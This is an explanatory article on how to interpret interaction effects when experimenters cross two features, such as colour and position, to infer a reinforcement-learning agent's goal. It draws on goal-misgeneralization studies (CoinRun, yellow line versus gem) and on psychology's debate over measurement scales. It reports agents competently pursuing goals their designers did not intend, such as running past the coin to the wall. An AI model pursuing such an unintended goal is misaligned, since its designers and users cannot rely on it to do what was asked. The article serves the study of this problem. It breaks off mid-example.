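# What an interaction between two crossed features implies about a reinforcement-learning agent's goal

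## Crossing two features in a test of an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game, where some of its actions earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes the rewarded actions more often. The designer chooses the reward, but the agent may end up pursuing something else. To investigate what it pursues, experimenters usually put the trained agent into situations that it never met in training and record what it does.

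A common test of an agent's goal varies two features of the environment independently, such as an object's colour and its position. Sometimes colour affects the agent's behaviour a lot when the object is on the right and very little when it is on the left. Statisticians call this an interaction. It may mean that the agent wants red objects on the right, but agents with quite different goals can produce the same pattern, and so can the way the experimenter measures or describes the behaviour.

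### Why training leaves the goal open

Suppose the rewarded object in every training maze is red and on the right. An agent can collect the full reward by heading for red things, by heading right whatever is there, or by going only for red things on the right. The training algorithm uses only the reward, which is the same for all three agents, so which one it produces depends on what the network happens to learn most easily.

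*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend. For example, the agent may cross a new maze quickly but go to the wrong object. It can still navigate, unlike an agent that gets stuck in every new maze, but it uses that skill to pursue a different goal.

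One of their cases was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

So the coin was not the goal. An agent that goes to the right-hand end of the course could be aiming either to move right or to reach the wall there. To separate these two goals, the experimenters built a version with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right, as expected if its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

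The same work contains a small crossed test of a different part of the system. The training method uses an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates at different stages of the course, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is a clean result for a crossed test, because the stage matters, the coin doesn't, and neither effect depends on the other feature.

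In another case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line's position was random, so the agent could not rely on it, but the colour and shape always occurred together. The researchers then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later traced this apparent preference for colour over shape in part to the colour channel through which the network detected the line.

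*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how often two features must occur separately in training before the reward favours the intended goal. Its example is a mouse that should find cheese but may learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually lies. A maze is non-distinguishing if every best way of getting to the corner is also a best way of getting to the cheese, so training in that maze gives no signal against going to the corner. Suppose a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing, and the total reward in any maze is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner by a best route loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε,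 training can therefore end with a corner-seeking mouse.

This proves that misgeneralization can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training courses, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the test.

### What "goal" means in these experiments

"Goal" here means whatever best predicts the agent's choices in new situations. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. None of these experimenters found a goal explicitly represented inside the network.

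MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour. If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time when it could go either way, the hypothesis that it wants cheese and sometimes errs predicts its moves better than a coin flip does, by 0.19 in log-probability. For a mouse that never errs the figure is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. They also suggest, without testing it, that true goals keep predicting behaviour when the environment changes, while spurious ones fit only the conditions in which the agent was observed. The new situations matter because "go to red" and "go right" predict behaviour equally well within the training mazes.

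Not everyone accepts that this measures anything in the agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The predictive sense of "goal" largely avoids that objection, since a prediction about the next maze is right or wrong whoever makes it. A drawback of this sense is that two goals count as one if they predict the same choices in every maze an experimenter could build.

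*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), citing earlier work by Amin and Singh, gives the conditions under which experiments on behaviour alone can in principle identify an agent's goal: the observer has full information and can design new environments, and the agent maximises its utility and generalises to those environments perfectly. Maze agents get stuck in corners and sometimes take the wrong object, so they do not meet the conditions that require perfect maximisation and generalisation. But experimenters can design the mazes, and the crossed design uses that freedom systematically.

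### The 2×2 design

The test with the red line and the yellow gem compares an object that has the right shape but the wrong colour with one that has the right colour but the wrong shape. The yellow line, which has both features, appears only in training, and the red gem, which has neither, never appears. The result therefore shows which feature outweighs the other, but not whether their effects add up or whether one feature matters only when the other is present. An experimenter would need to test all four combinations to find that out.

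A feature that the experimenter varies is a factor, each of its settings is a level, and each combination of levels from different factors is a cell. Two factors with two levels each make a 2×2 design with four cells. Everything else should vary at random. In the original yellow-line experiment, the mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and had random layouts and background textures, so that a preference could not be the effect of one maze's layout.

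Researchers usually record which object the agent reaches first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to seek objects of a particular colour and shape, then ran each agent through 100 new mazes for every pair of test objects. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. This measure is a slightly noisy sign of which object the agent is pursuing, because one object may lie on the way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimated the noise by putting an invisible object into 5×5 mazes. The agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the yellow line.

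The discussion from here on uses an invented example. An agent has learned to find an object that was always red and always on the right in training. Each test maze contains one test object, which is either red or blue and either on the right or on the left. It also contains a distractor, which gives no reward and looks the same in all four combinations of color and side. The table shows the share of mazes in which the agent reaches the test object first.

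| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Blue | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The agent's rate is p11 with the red object on the right, p10 with red on the left, p01 with blue on the right and p00 with blue on the left. On the right, changing the object from blue to red raises the rate from 0.27 to 0.88, a gain of 0.61. On the left, the same change raises it from 0.02 to 0.27, a gain of 0.25. The main effect of colour is the average of the two gains, 0.43. The main effect of position is also 0.43, because p10 and p01 are equal.

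The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.36. Written out in full, the interaction contrast is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) derives the same contrast in a perhaps more intuitive way. For the blue object on the left, changing its color to red alone adds 0.25, and moving it to the right alone also adds 0.25. If the effects were additive, making both changes would add 0.50, but it adds 0.86. The excess is again 0.36, and a positive interaction like this one is called super-additive.

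With 100 independent mazes in each cell, the standard error of the contrast is about 0.07, so a contrast of 0.36 is about five standard errors from zero and is not plausibly due to chance variation among mazes. This calculation applies to one trained agent and does not account for variation between training runs, so a second agent trained by the same procedure may need its own table.

When two features interact, the main effect of one also depends on how the levels of the other are weighted. Zhao and Ding (2021) point out in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* that the standard main effect gives equal weight to both levels of the other factor, and that other weights are just as legitimate. If three quarters of the test mazes had the object on the right, the average effect of colour would be 0.52 instead of 0.43. The difference equals the change in weight times the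 interaction, 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, so it would be zero without an interaction. We therefore can't give a single figure for how much this agent cares about red without specifying where the red objects are.

The same problem occurs in statistical software, where it is easier to overlook. If an analyst codes blue and left as 0 and red and right as 1, the regression coefficient for colour is 0.25, which is the effect of colour on the left only. If the analyst codes the levels as −1 and +1 and doubles the coefficients, as is customary, the colour effect is the standard 0.43, but the interaction appears as 0.18. All of these numbers correctly describe the same table, so anyone comparing two studies needs to check the coding first.

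### From choices to values

Besides the probabilities, experimenters usually want to know how much the object's features are worth to the agent. For this they need a model that connects value with choice. Value here means the score that the model assigns to an object or outcome. Experimenters estimate this score by fitting the model to the agent's behaviour, not by inspecting its network.

The usual connection uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.73 has about 1, and 0.95 has about 3. Probabilities below 0.5 have negative log-odds, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

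The logistic choice rule states that the log-odds of choosing object A over object B equal the difference between their values:

log[p/(1 − p)] = v(A) − v(B), or equally p = 1/(1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B))).

The agent chooses each of two equally valuable objects half the time. As the difference in value grows, it chooses the better object more often, but the probability never reaches 1.

An experiment can contradict the rule. If the agent takes A over B with probability 0.73, and B over C with probability 0.73, each difference in value is 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2, and the agent should take A over C with probability 0.88. Brown and Young tested a looser version of this prediction. They fitted a score to every object using some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for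 89.73% of those pairs, although training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that one ranking underlies most of the choices, but weaker evidence for the exact logistic curve, because a different curve with the same ranking would have given the same predictions.

In the invented example the agent can reach the test object first, reach the distractor first, or run out of time. The same rule extends to several options, and it then gives

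log[p/(1 − p)] = v(test object) − c,

where c stands for the combined pull of the alternatives. If that pull is the same in all four cells, c drops out of every comparison between them, and a difference in log-odds is simply a difference in the value of the test object.

### Six readings of one table

Four possible explanations of the 0.36 concern the agent. It may have a conjunctive goal, valuing an object that is both red and on the right more than the sum of what each feature contributes. It may have a context-dependent goal, such as pursuing red objects only when they are on the right, without valuing the right-hand side itself. It may have a binding failure, registering the colours and positions in the maze but assigning them to the wrong objects. Or it may have competing drives, one towards red things and one towards the right-hand side, which together determine where it goes.

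The test itself could also explain the interaction in two ways. First, the interaction may come from the scale of measurement, since probabilities can show an interaction even when each feature adds a fixed amount of value. Second, the agent may encode the features differently from the experimenter, so the network may respond to a different contrast from the one the experimenter labels "red" and "blue", or "right" and "left".

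## Interactions produced by the scale of measurement

An agent with an additive goal, under which colour and position each add a fixed amount of value, can produce the invented table exactly. Suppose a blue object on the left is worth −4 to the agent, relative to the combined pull of everything else in the maze. Making the object red adds 3, and moving it to the right adds 3. The logistic choice rule then gives these rates:

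| Test object | Value relative to the alternatives | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, left | −4 | 0.02 |
| Red, left | −1 | 0.27 |
| Blue, right | −1 | 0.27 |
| Red, right | 2 | 0.88 |

The interaction contrast in value is 2 − (−1) − (−1) + (−4) = 0. Red adds as much value for this agent on the left as on the right, so the contrast of 0.36 in the rates comes entirely from the logistic function.

An experimenter sees only the rates and has to infer the goal from them. The log-odds of the four printed rates have a contrast of 0.09, which comes from rounding the rates. But with 100 mazes in each cell, the standard error of the contrast is about 0.84. Most of this comes from the blue object on the left, which the agent reaches in only about two mazes, so one success more or less changes the log-odds a lot. The table therefore fits an additive goal, but it would also fit a goal under which the combination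 is worth an extra 1.5, half as much as redness.

### How floors, ceilings and noise create interactions

The logistic curve is steepest where the rate is 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1. Its slope at a rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 but only 0.02 at a rate of 0.02. On the left, the change from blue to red starts on the flat part of the curve, so 3 units of value add 0.25 to the rate. On the right, the same 3 units cross the steep part and add 0.61.

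The size of the interaction, and even its sign, therefore depends on where the four cells lie on the curve. An experimenter can move all four at once by making the distractor less attractive. The additive agent above would then behave as follows:

| Pull of the alternatives | Blue, left | One feature only | Red, right | Contrast in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
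| Lower by 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Lower by 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The agent and its goal are the same in all three rows, but someone who ran only the last version might conclude that red and right are substitutes for this agent.

An interaction in the rates can be unavoidable when they are near 0% or 100%. If an agent reaches an object with neither feature in 20% of mazes and an object with either feature alone in 70%, additive rates would require it to reach an object with both in 120%. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, calculated that if three of the four rates are picked at random between 0 and 1, then in a third of cases no possible fourth rate makes the rates additive. On the log-odds scale, a suitable fourth rate always exists.

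A floor can also hide a real interaction. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* describes a memory experiment in which 9 of the 20 participants with the least practice scored zero after a week. Faster forgetting in that group may have gone unnoticed, because a score cannot fall below zero.

In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) distinguish three sources of an interaction in probabilities. Their model describes social networks in which each person repeatedly chooses whether to form a friendship, drop one or do nothing. An objective function scores the options, and a multinomial logistic rule turns the scores into probabilities. A "conceptual" interaction is part of the objective function. A "mechanical" interaction comes only from the curvature of the logistic rule. A "scaling-induced" interaction arises when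 choices are noisier in some situations than in others, because the probabilities depend on the scores divided by the size of the noise.

The interaction of 0.36 in the invented table comes from the scale of measurement, and converting the rates to log-odds removes it. The conversion does not remove an interaction caused by unequal noise. The agent never met the object on the left in training, so its choices might well be more erratic there. If the noise on that side is twice as large, the values −4 and −1 act like −2 and −0.5. Colour then changes the log-odds by 1.5 on the left and by 3 on the right, although red is worth 3 in both places.

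Accidental arrivals cause a similar problem. Suppose the additive agent reaches the test object by accident in 20% of mazes, about as often as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agent stepped on the invisible object, and follows the logistic rule in the rest. Its rates are then 0.21, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.90, and the contrast in their log-odds is 1.64. An analyst who relied on the log-odds would report a substantial interaction in value where there is none.

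### Removable and crossover interactions

Psychologists have long had the same problem with memory tests. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and recall drops more in one condition. A researcher who concludes that forgetting is faster there is making a claim about the quality of the stored information, but has measured the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four rising curves that could relate the two. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that forgetting was slower in the condition where recall had dropped more.

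An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. A crossover interaction is not removable. Suppose an agent reaches red objects more often than blue ones on the right, but blue ones more often than red ones on the left. Any order-preserving change of scale keeps both rankings, so the effect of red over blue stays positive on the right and negative on the left. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, so it cannot be zero.

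Crossovers occur in real data. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a study of one type of hormone-replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Users of the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of non-users among women of normal weight, but 0.67 times the risk among obese women.

If neither factor reverses direction and no two lines touch, some scale always removes the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) includes a short proof by the psychologist Geoffrey Iverson. Applied to the invented table, the proof starts by giving the three highest cells any new numbers that keep their order, for example 10 for red on the right and 9 for each of the cells with one feature. The lowest cell then gets the number that makes the contrast zero, here 9 + 9 − 10 = 8. This number is always below the others, because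 the number subtracted is larger than either number added. The new scale therefore preserves the order of all four cells and removes the interaction.

Removability is therefore a weak finding, since it holds for every 2×2 table without a reversal or a tie. The invented table meets a much stricter condition, because it is additive on a particular scale that the experimenter could have chosen before seeing any data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a paper on survey answers, offers a middle course by measuring how far a change of scale departs from a straight line. A researcher can then ask how curved the scale would have to be to overturn a result, and whether that much curvature is plausible.

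Knowing the curve's general shape can also help. If the curve only flattens as it rises, an interaction in which the lines spread apart towards higher rates must also exist in the underlying quantity. Loftus showed that knowing only that the curve is S-shaped is no more useful than knowing only that it rises, because an S-shaped curve bends upwards in one part and downwards in another. But above 0.5, the logistic curve only flattens, so if the logistic rule holds and all four rates are above 0.5, a positive contrast in the rates implies a positive contrast in value. In that range, two features with additive values would produce a negative contrast in the rates.

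*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) reported that few psychologists knew of the distinction 33 years after Loftus's paper. Of 100 students and staff who saw a plot of a removable interaction, only four identified it as one. The researchers also examined 66 significant 2×2 interactions from one year of a journal on ageing, and classed only four as clearly nonremovable.

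They regard floors and ceilings as symptoms of a more general problem, which is that the measure and the underlying quantity are rarely linearly related. Their simplest example has neither a floor nor a ceiling. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

Berrington de González and Cox are less strict. They point out that anyone who accepted only reversals as evidence would overlook many important interactions. Their main example is a study of asbestos, smoking and lung cancer, which gives the risk relative to people with neither exposure:

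| | Not a current smoker | Current smoker |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 1.0 | 21.7 |
| Asbestos | 10.2 | 43.1 |

If the two risks added, people with both exposures would have a relative risk of 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. If they multiplied, it would be 21.7 × 10.2, or about 221. The observed relative risk of 43.1 is significantly below the multiplicative figure but not significantly above the additive one. So the exposures act independently on the additive scale but weaken each other's effect on the multiplicative scale, and biological knowledge is rarely enough to determine which scale is right.

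The invented table has the same ambiguity. Changing the object from blue to red multiplies the agent's rate by 13.5 on the left and by 3.3 on the right, so colour has a larger effect on the left when measured as a ratio. The effect is larger on the right when measured as a difference, and equal on both sides when measured in log-odds.

The researchers in the asbestos study wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on the number of extra cancers, so the additive scale was the right one. Likewise, someone who wants to know how often an agent will miss its object in a given kind of maze should use the rates. The 0.36 is then a real fact about the agent's behaviour, and is doubtful only as evidence about what the agent values.

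### The smallest of the three effects

Garcia-Marques and colleagues give a quick way to classify a 2×2 table, which is to compare the interaction with the two main effects, after halving the interaction contrast to make the three comparable. If a is the gain from blue to red on the right and b is the same gain on the left, the main effect of colour is (a + b)/2 and half the interaction contrast is (a − b)/2. Half the interaction contrast is larger in absolute size than the main effect of colour only if a and b have opposite signs, which is a crossover. The two are equal in absolute size only if a or b is zero.

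The same holds for position. An interaction is therefore a crossover if it is larger than the smaller main effect, and removable if it is smaller than both. In the invented table, both main effects are 0.43 and the halved interaction is 0.18, so the interaction is removable.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues also show that some order-preserving change of scale removes whichever of the three effects is smallest, whether it is the interaction or a main effect. In one of their examples, the cells in the top row are 16 and 1 and those in the bottom row are 4 and 4, so the top row has the higher average. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the cells into 4 and 0, and 2 and 2. Both rows now average 2, so the main effect of the row is gone, but the interaction remains. An experimenter who finds a strong crossover and a slight overall preference for red should therefore doubt the preference more than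 the crossover.

The pattern that most strongly suggests a conjunctive goal occurs when an agent always goes to the red object on the right and never to the other three, so that the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Both main effects and the halved interaction are then 0.5. In a plot, the lines for red and blue touch on the left but do not cross. Strictly speaking, no order-preserving scale removes this interaction, because equal rates stay equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on an exact tie, which no experiment can establish.

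At a rate near zero, a tie is particularly weak evidence. An agent to which red and right are each worth 10.5, with no bonus for the combination, could have values of −16 for an object with neither feature, −5.5 for an object with only one, and 5 for an object with both. The logistic rule then gives rates of 0.0000001, 0.004 and 0.993. In 100 mazes per cell, this additive agent would quite often fail to reach any object with only one of the features, and it would nearly always reach the red one on the right. Values this far apart are plausible because any agent that rarely errs must have them.

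### Testing for an interaction in value

A less attractive distractor would tell this additive agent from a conjunctive one. Suppose a conjunctive agent gives a value of −5.5 to all three of the objects it ignores and 5 to the red object on the right. The experimenter then reduces the pull of the alternatives by 5.5:

| Agent | Pull of the alternatives | Blue, left | Red, left | Blue, right | Red, right |
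|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Conjunctive | Original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Additive | Lower by 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Conjunctive | Lower by 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two agents look the same with the original distractor. With the weaker one, the additive agent still never goes to the blue object on the left, while the conjunctive agent goes to it as often as to the objects with one feature. The conjunctive agent's three lower cells are still tied, but a tie at 0.50 is much better evidence of equality in log-odds than a tie at zero. An error of five percentage points corresponds to only 0.2 in log-odds around 0.50, but could hide a difference of any size around zero.

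Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend a related method called matching. In a maze experiment, one could adjust the distractor separately for each side until the agent reaches the blue object in half the mazes on each side, and then change the object to red. Because both sides start from the same point on the curve, equal gains in value produce equal gains in the rate, whatever the curve's shape. If red raises the rate to 0.95 on the right and only to 0.73 on the left, it adds more value on the right. This conclusion doesn't need the logistic rule, but it assumes that the same curve, with the same amount of noise, applies on both sides.

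Garcia-Marques and colleagues also suggest trying to turn a suspected interaction into a crossover by adding a main effect that works against an existing one. For example, suppose moving an object from left to right adds 3 to its value if it is blue and 5 if it is red. The experimenter then puts the left-hand objects closer to the start, by enough to add 4 to their value. Moving an object to the right now lowers its value by 1 if it is blue and raises it by 1 if it is red, which is a crossover. For an additive agent the two changes would always be equal, so no distance could give them opposite signs. The method relies on closeness adding the same amount to the value of red and blue objects.

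When none of this is possible, experimenters should at least report the contrast in both rates and log-odds. An interaction with the same sign on several plausible scales is more credible than one that appears on only one, though agreement among a few scales is not proof. Berrington de González and Cox warn against searching for a scale that removes the interaction, because an effect on, say, the cube root of a rate would be hard to interpret.

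Using three levels of each factor gives a test that does not depend on the scale at all. It comes from conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. The theory asks whether the order of the cells alone is compatible with a sum of two separate contributions. One requirement is double cancellation. Loftus illustrates it with two 3×3 tables, which differ in a single cell. Here they are with colours and positions as labels:

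| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Orange | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 in the first table, 0.55 in the second |

In both tables, the agent reaches red in the middle more often than orange on the right (0.70 against 0.65), and orange on the left more often than blue in the middle (0.45 against 0.35). If values are additive, this means

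red + middle > orange + right, and

orange + left > blue + middle.

Adding the two lines and cancelling "orange" and "middle", which appear on both sides, leaves

red + left > blue + right.

An additive agent must therefore reach red on the left more often than blue on the right. The agent in the first table does, at rates of 0.50 and 0.40. A suitable set of values is 6 for red, 4 for orange and 0 for blue, and 3 for right, 2 for middle and 0 for left. The nine sums have the same order as the nine rates, including the tie at 0.50.

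In the second table the comparison is 0.50 against 0.55, so no order-preserving change of scale can make the table additive. The table still has no crossover, because red has a higher rate than orange and orange a higher rate than blue in every position, and the rate rises from left to right for every colour. Any 2×2 part of the table, taken alone, would have shown only a removable interaction.

The test is uninformative when the first two comparisons point in opposite directions, because additivity then implies nothing about the third. The comparisons also involve sampling error, and for a long time researchers had no statistical procedure for deciding whether an interaction was removable, until Dunn and Anderson (2024) developed one in *The monotonic linear model*.

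### Whether log-odds is the natural scale for an agent

One might object that these worries come from psychology, where nobody knows the rule that turns memory into answers. For many trained agents, the rule that produces actions is known. The network computes a score for each action, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the logistic function, or with softmax if there are more than two actions, and samples from them. The log-odds of one action against another therefore equal the difference between their scores. On this view, log-odds is the correct scale, and an interaction on it is an interaction in the agent.

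Wagenmakers and colleagues answer a similar objection by doubting that a single correct scale exists. A psychological model may describe a decision by the rate at which evidence builds up, but that rate depends on the firing of nerve cells, and effects that add at one level may not add at the other. This is less of a problem for a sampling agent, at least for a single action, because the last step, from scores to probabilities, is known exactly.

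However, the experiments usually record whether the agent reaches an object, which takes many actions. This makes little difference in one special case, a corridor with the test object n squares away in one direction and the distractor n squares away in the other. If the agent steps towards the test object with the same odds at every square, the log-odds of reaching it first are n times the log-odds of a single step. Effects that add for one step therefore add for the whole trip, provided that n stays the same. But suppose n is four when the test object is on the right and two when it is on the left. Then colour has twice the effect on the log-odds of reaching the test object first when it is on the right, although colour has the same effect on every step.

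In other mazes, additivity fails even with equal distances. Suppose the agent passes the entrance to the test object's passage up to 20 times before time runs out, and can turn in on any pass. Let the log-odds of turning in on each pass be additive: −6 for blue on the left, −4 for each object with one feature, and −2 for red on the right. The chance of turning in at least once is 1 − (1 − s)^20, where s is the chance on one pass, which gives rates of 0.05, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.92. The log-odds of these rates have a contrast of 1.13. Gotthardt and Steglich describe a similar effect in friendship networks, where each new opportunity to form a tie can act only on the probability that the tie does not exist yet.

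The objection also fails for an agent that always takes the action with the highest score, as some experimenters have their agents do in tests. Such an agent doesn't sample its actions, so its rates lie between 0 and 1 only because the mazes differ. The curve that connects value to rate depends on how the mazes differ, and it need not be logistic.

For an agent that does sample, an experimenter can avoid the problem by measuring a single decision. The test maze would have one junction, where one action leads to the test object and another to the distractor. The experimenter would read the probabilities of the two actions directly from the network instead of counting arrivals. This also gives exact log-odds for cells where the agent would almost never reach the object.

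## Features the agent encodes differently from the experimenter

An interaction that survives every change of scale can still have nothing to do with the agent's goal. Suppose an agent goes to any object it can detect, and detects objects by their contrast with the floor. The floor happens to be green on the right of the maze and red on the left. An experimenter who crosses colour with position could then find these rates:

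| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The agent reaches red objects on the right and green objects on the left. It reaches red objects on the left and green objects on the right only by accident, because they are the same colour as the floor. If the experimenter describes the cells by contrast with the floor, the table has one main effect and no interaction. Describing them by colour and side instead produces a crossover interaction, in which the effect of colour reverses between the sides and the agent seems to want a different colour on each.

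If red and right are coded as +1, and green and left as −1, contrast is the product of colour and position, with +1 meaning that the object stands out and −1 that it doesn't. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, shows that if a third factor always equals the product of two others, an experimenter cannot estimate its main effect separately from their interaction. More mazes of the same kind would not help, so the experimenter has to change the floor so that contrast no longer always equals the product of colour and position.

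Berrington de González and Cox treat quantitative factors as coordinates that another coordinate system may replace. For example, an agent that prefers objects with a larger area may show an interaction between height and width, because widening a tall object adds more area than widening a short one.

### The study of colour and shape in mazes

The best-documented case is Ramanauskas and Şimşek's follow-up to the yellow-line experiment, in which agents had seemed to prefer colour to shape. The program drew each maze at 512×512 pixels but shrank it to 64×64 before passing it to the agent, so in the largest mazes a square was only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. So when an agent went to the yellow gem, the red line was often missing from the image it received. The gem and the original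 line also had slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

The researchers then built a simpler version. The maze was always 5×5 and had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in eight pure colours, with each of the image's red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off. A training run now took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then ran through the same 1,000 new mazes.

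Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could tell a change of goal from a loss of ability. To allow for the 20% rate of accidental contact, they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it. A higher figure suggests that the agent avoids the other object. Agents trained on a red line exceeded 80% when the alternative was a blue or green line, which they may have treated as a wall.

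Most agents trained on the yellow line preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. An experimenter who tested only red lines would have concluded that these agents choose by colour, and one who tested only green lines, that many choose by shape.

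Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents detect the line through one colour channel. A yellow pixel has full red, full green and no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training doesn't favour either. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line is absent. The reverse is true in the red channel.

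The background textures were unevenly distributed across the channels, which could explain why red and green lines gave different results. With black backgrounds and 100 new agents, the results for the two colors were much more similar. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

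If the green channel explains the apparent colour preference, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the agents confirmed this, with the first preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Chance variation among mazes can explain little of the rest, because each agent was tested on 1,000 mazes, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it can't have relied on the green channel alone. It had perhaps also learned something about shape.

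Another result fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red channel. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Only about half did, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps the other agents avoided the yellow line because of its green component, which the goal never had in training.

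### How a single channel produces a colour-by-shape interaction

Consider an invented agent that learned to find a yellow line on a black background and responds only to the green channel. It goes to lines reliably and to gems less reliably. The experimenter crosses colour (yellow or red) with shape (line or gem), and the agent reaches any object it cannot detect in 20% of mazes:

| Test object | Content of the green channel | Rate |
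|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Line | 0.95 |
| Yellow gem | Gem | 0.50 |
| Red line | Nothing | 0.20 |
| Red gem | Nothing | 0.20 |

Changing the gem to a line raises the rate by 0.45 if the object is yellow but does not change it if the object is red. The interaction contrast is 0.45 in rates and 2.94 in log-odds. The two red objects give this agent the same input, so their difference in shape could not have affected the rate. The interaction is therefore not strong evidence that the agent values the combination of yellow and line, or that it cares about shape only when the object is yellow.

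Suppose the experimenter uses green instead of red. Yellow and green objects are identical in the green channel, so the rates are 0.95 for both lines and 0.50 for both gems, and the interaction is gone. An agent that responds only to the red channel shows the interaction with yellow and green objects but not with yellow and red ones. So whether colour and shape interact depends on which two colours the experimenter picked. "It wants yellow lines" describes the first table correctly but wrongly predicts that the first agent will ignore a green line.

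Unequal visibility can have a similar effect even if the agent uses all three channels. Suppose an agent responds only to colour, with a rate of 0.95 for yellow objects it can detect and 0.20 for everything else. Suppose also that lines are visible in half the mazes and gems in 80%, as in the sample from the original environment. The rate is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575 for yellow lines and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80 for yellow gems. Yellow raises the rate by 0.375 for lines and 0.60 for gems, although the agent does not respond to shape.

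### Why each agent needs its own analysis

Because the channel an agent uses can depend on its seed, two agents from the same training procedure can need different explanations. An average over agents may then show an interaction that none of them has. Suppose half the agents respond only to colour and half only to shape, and each reaches an object in 95% of mazes if its feature is present and in 20% if it is absent:

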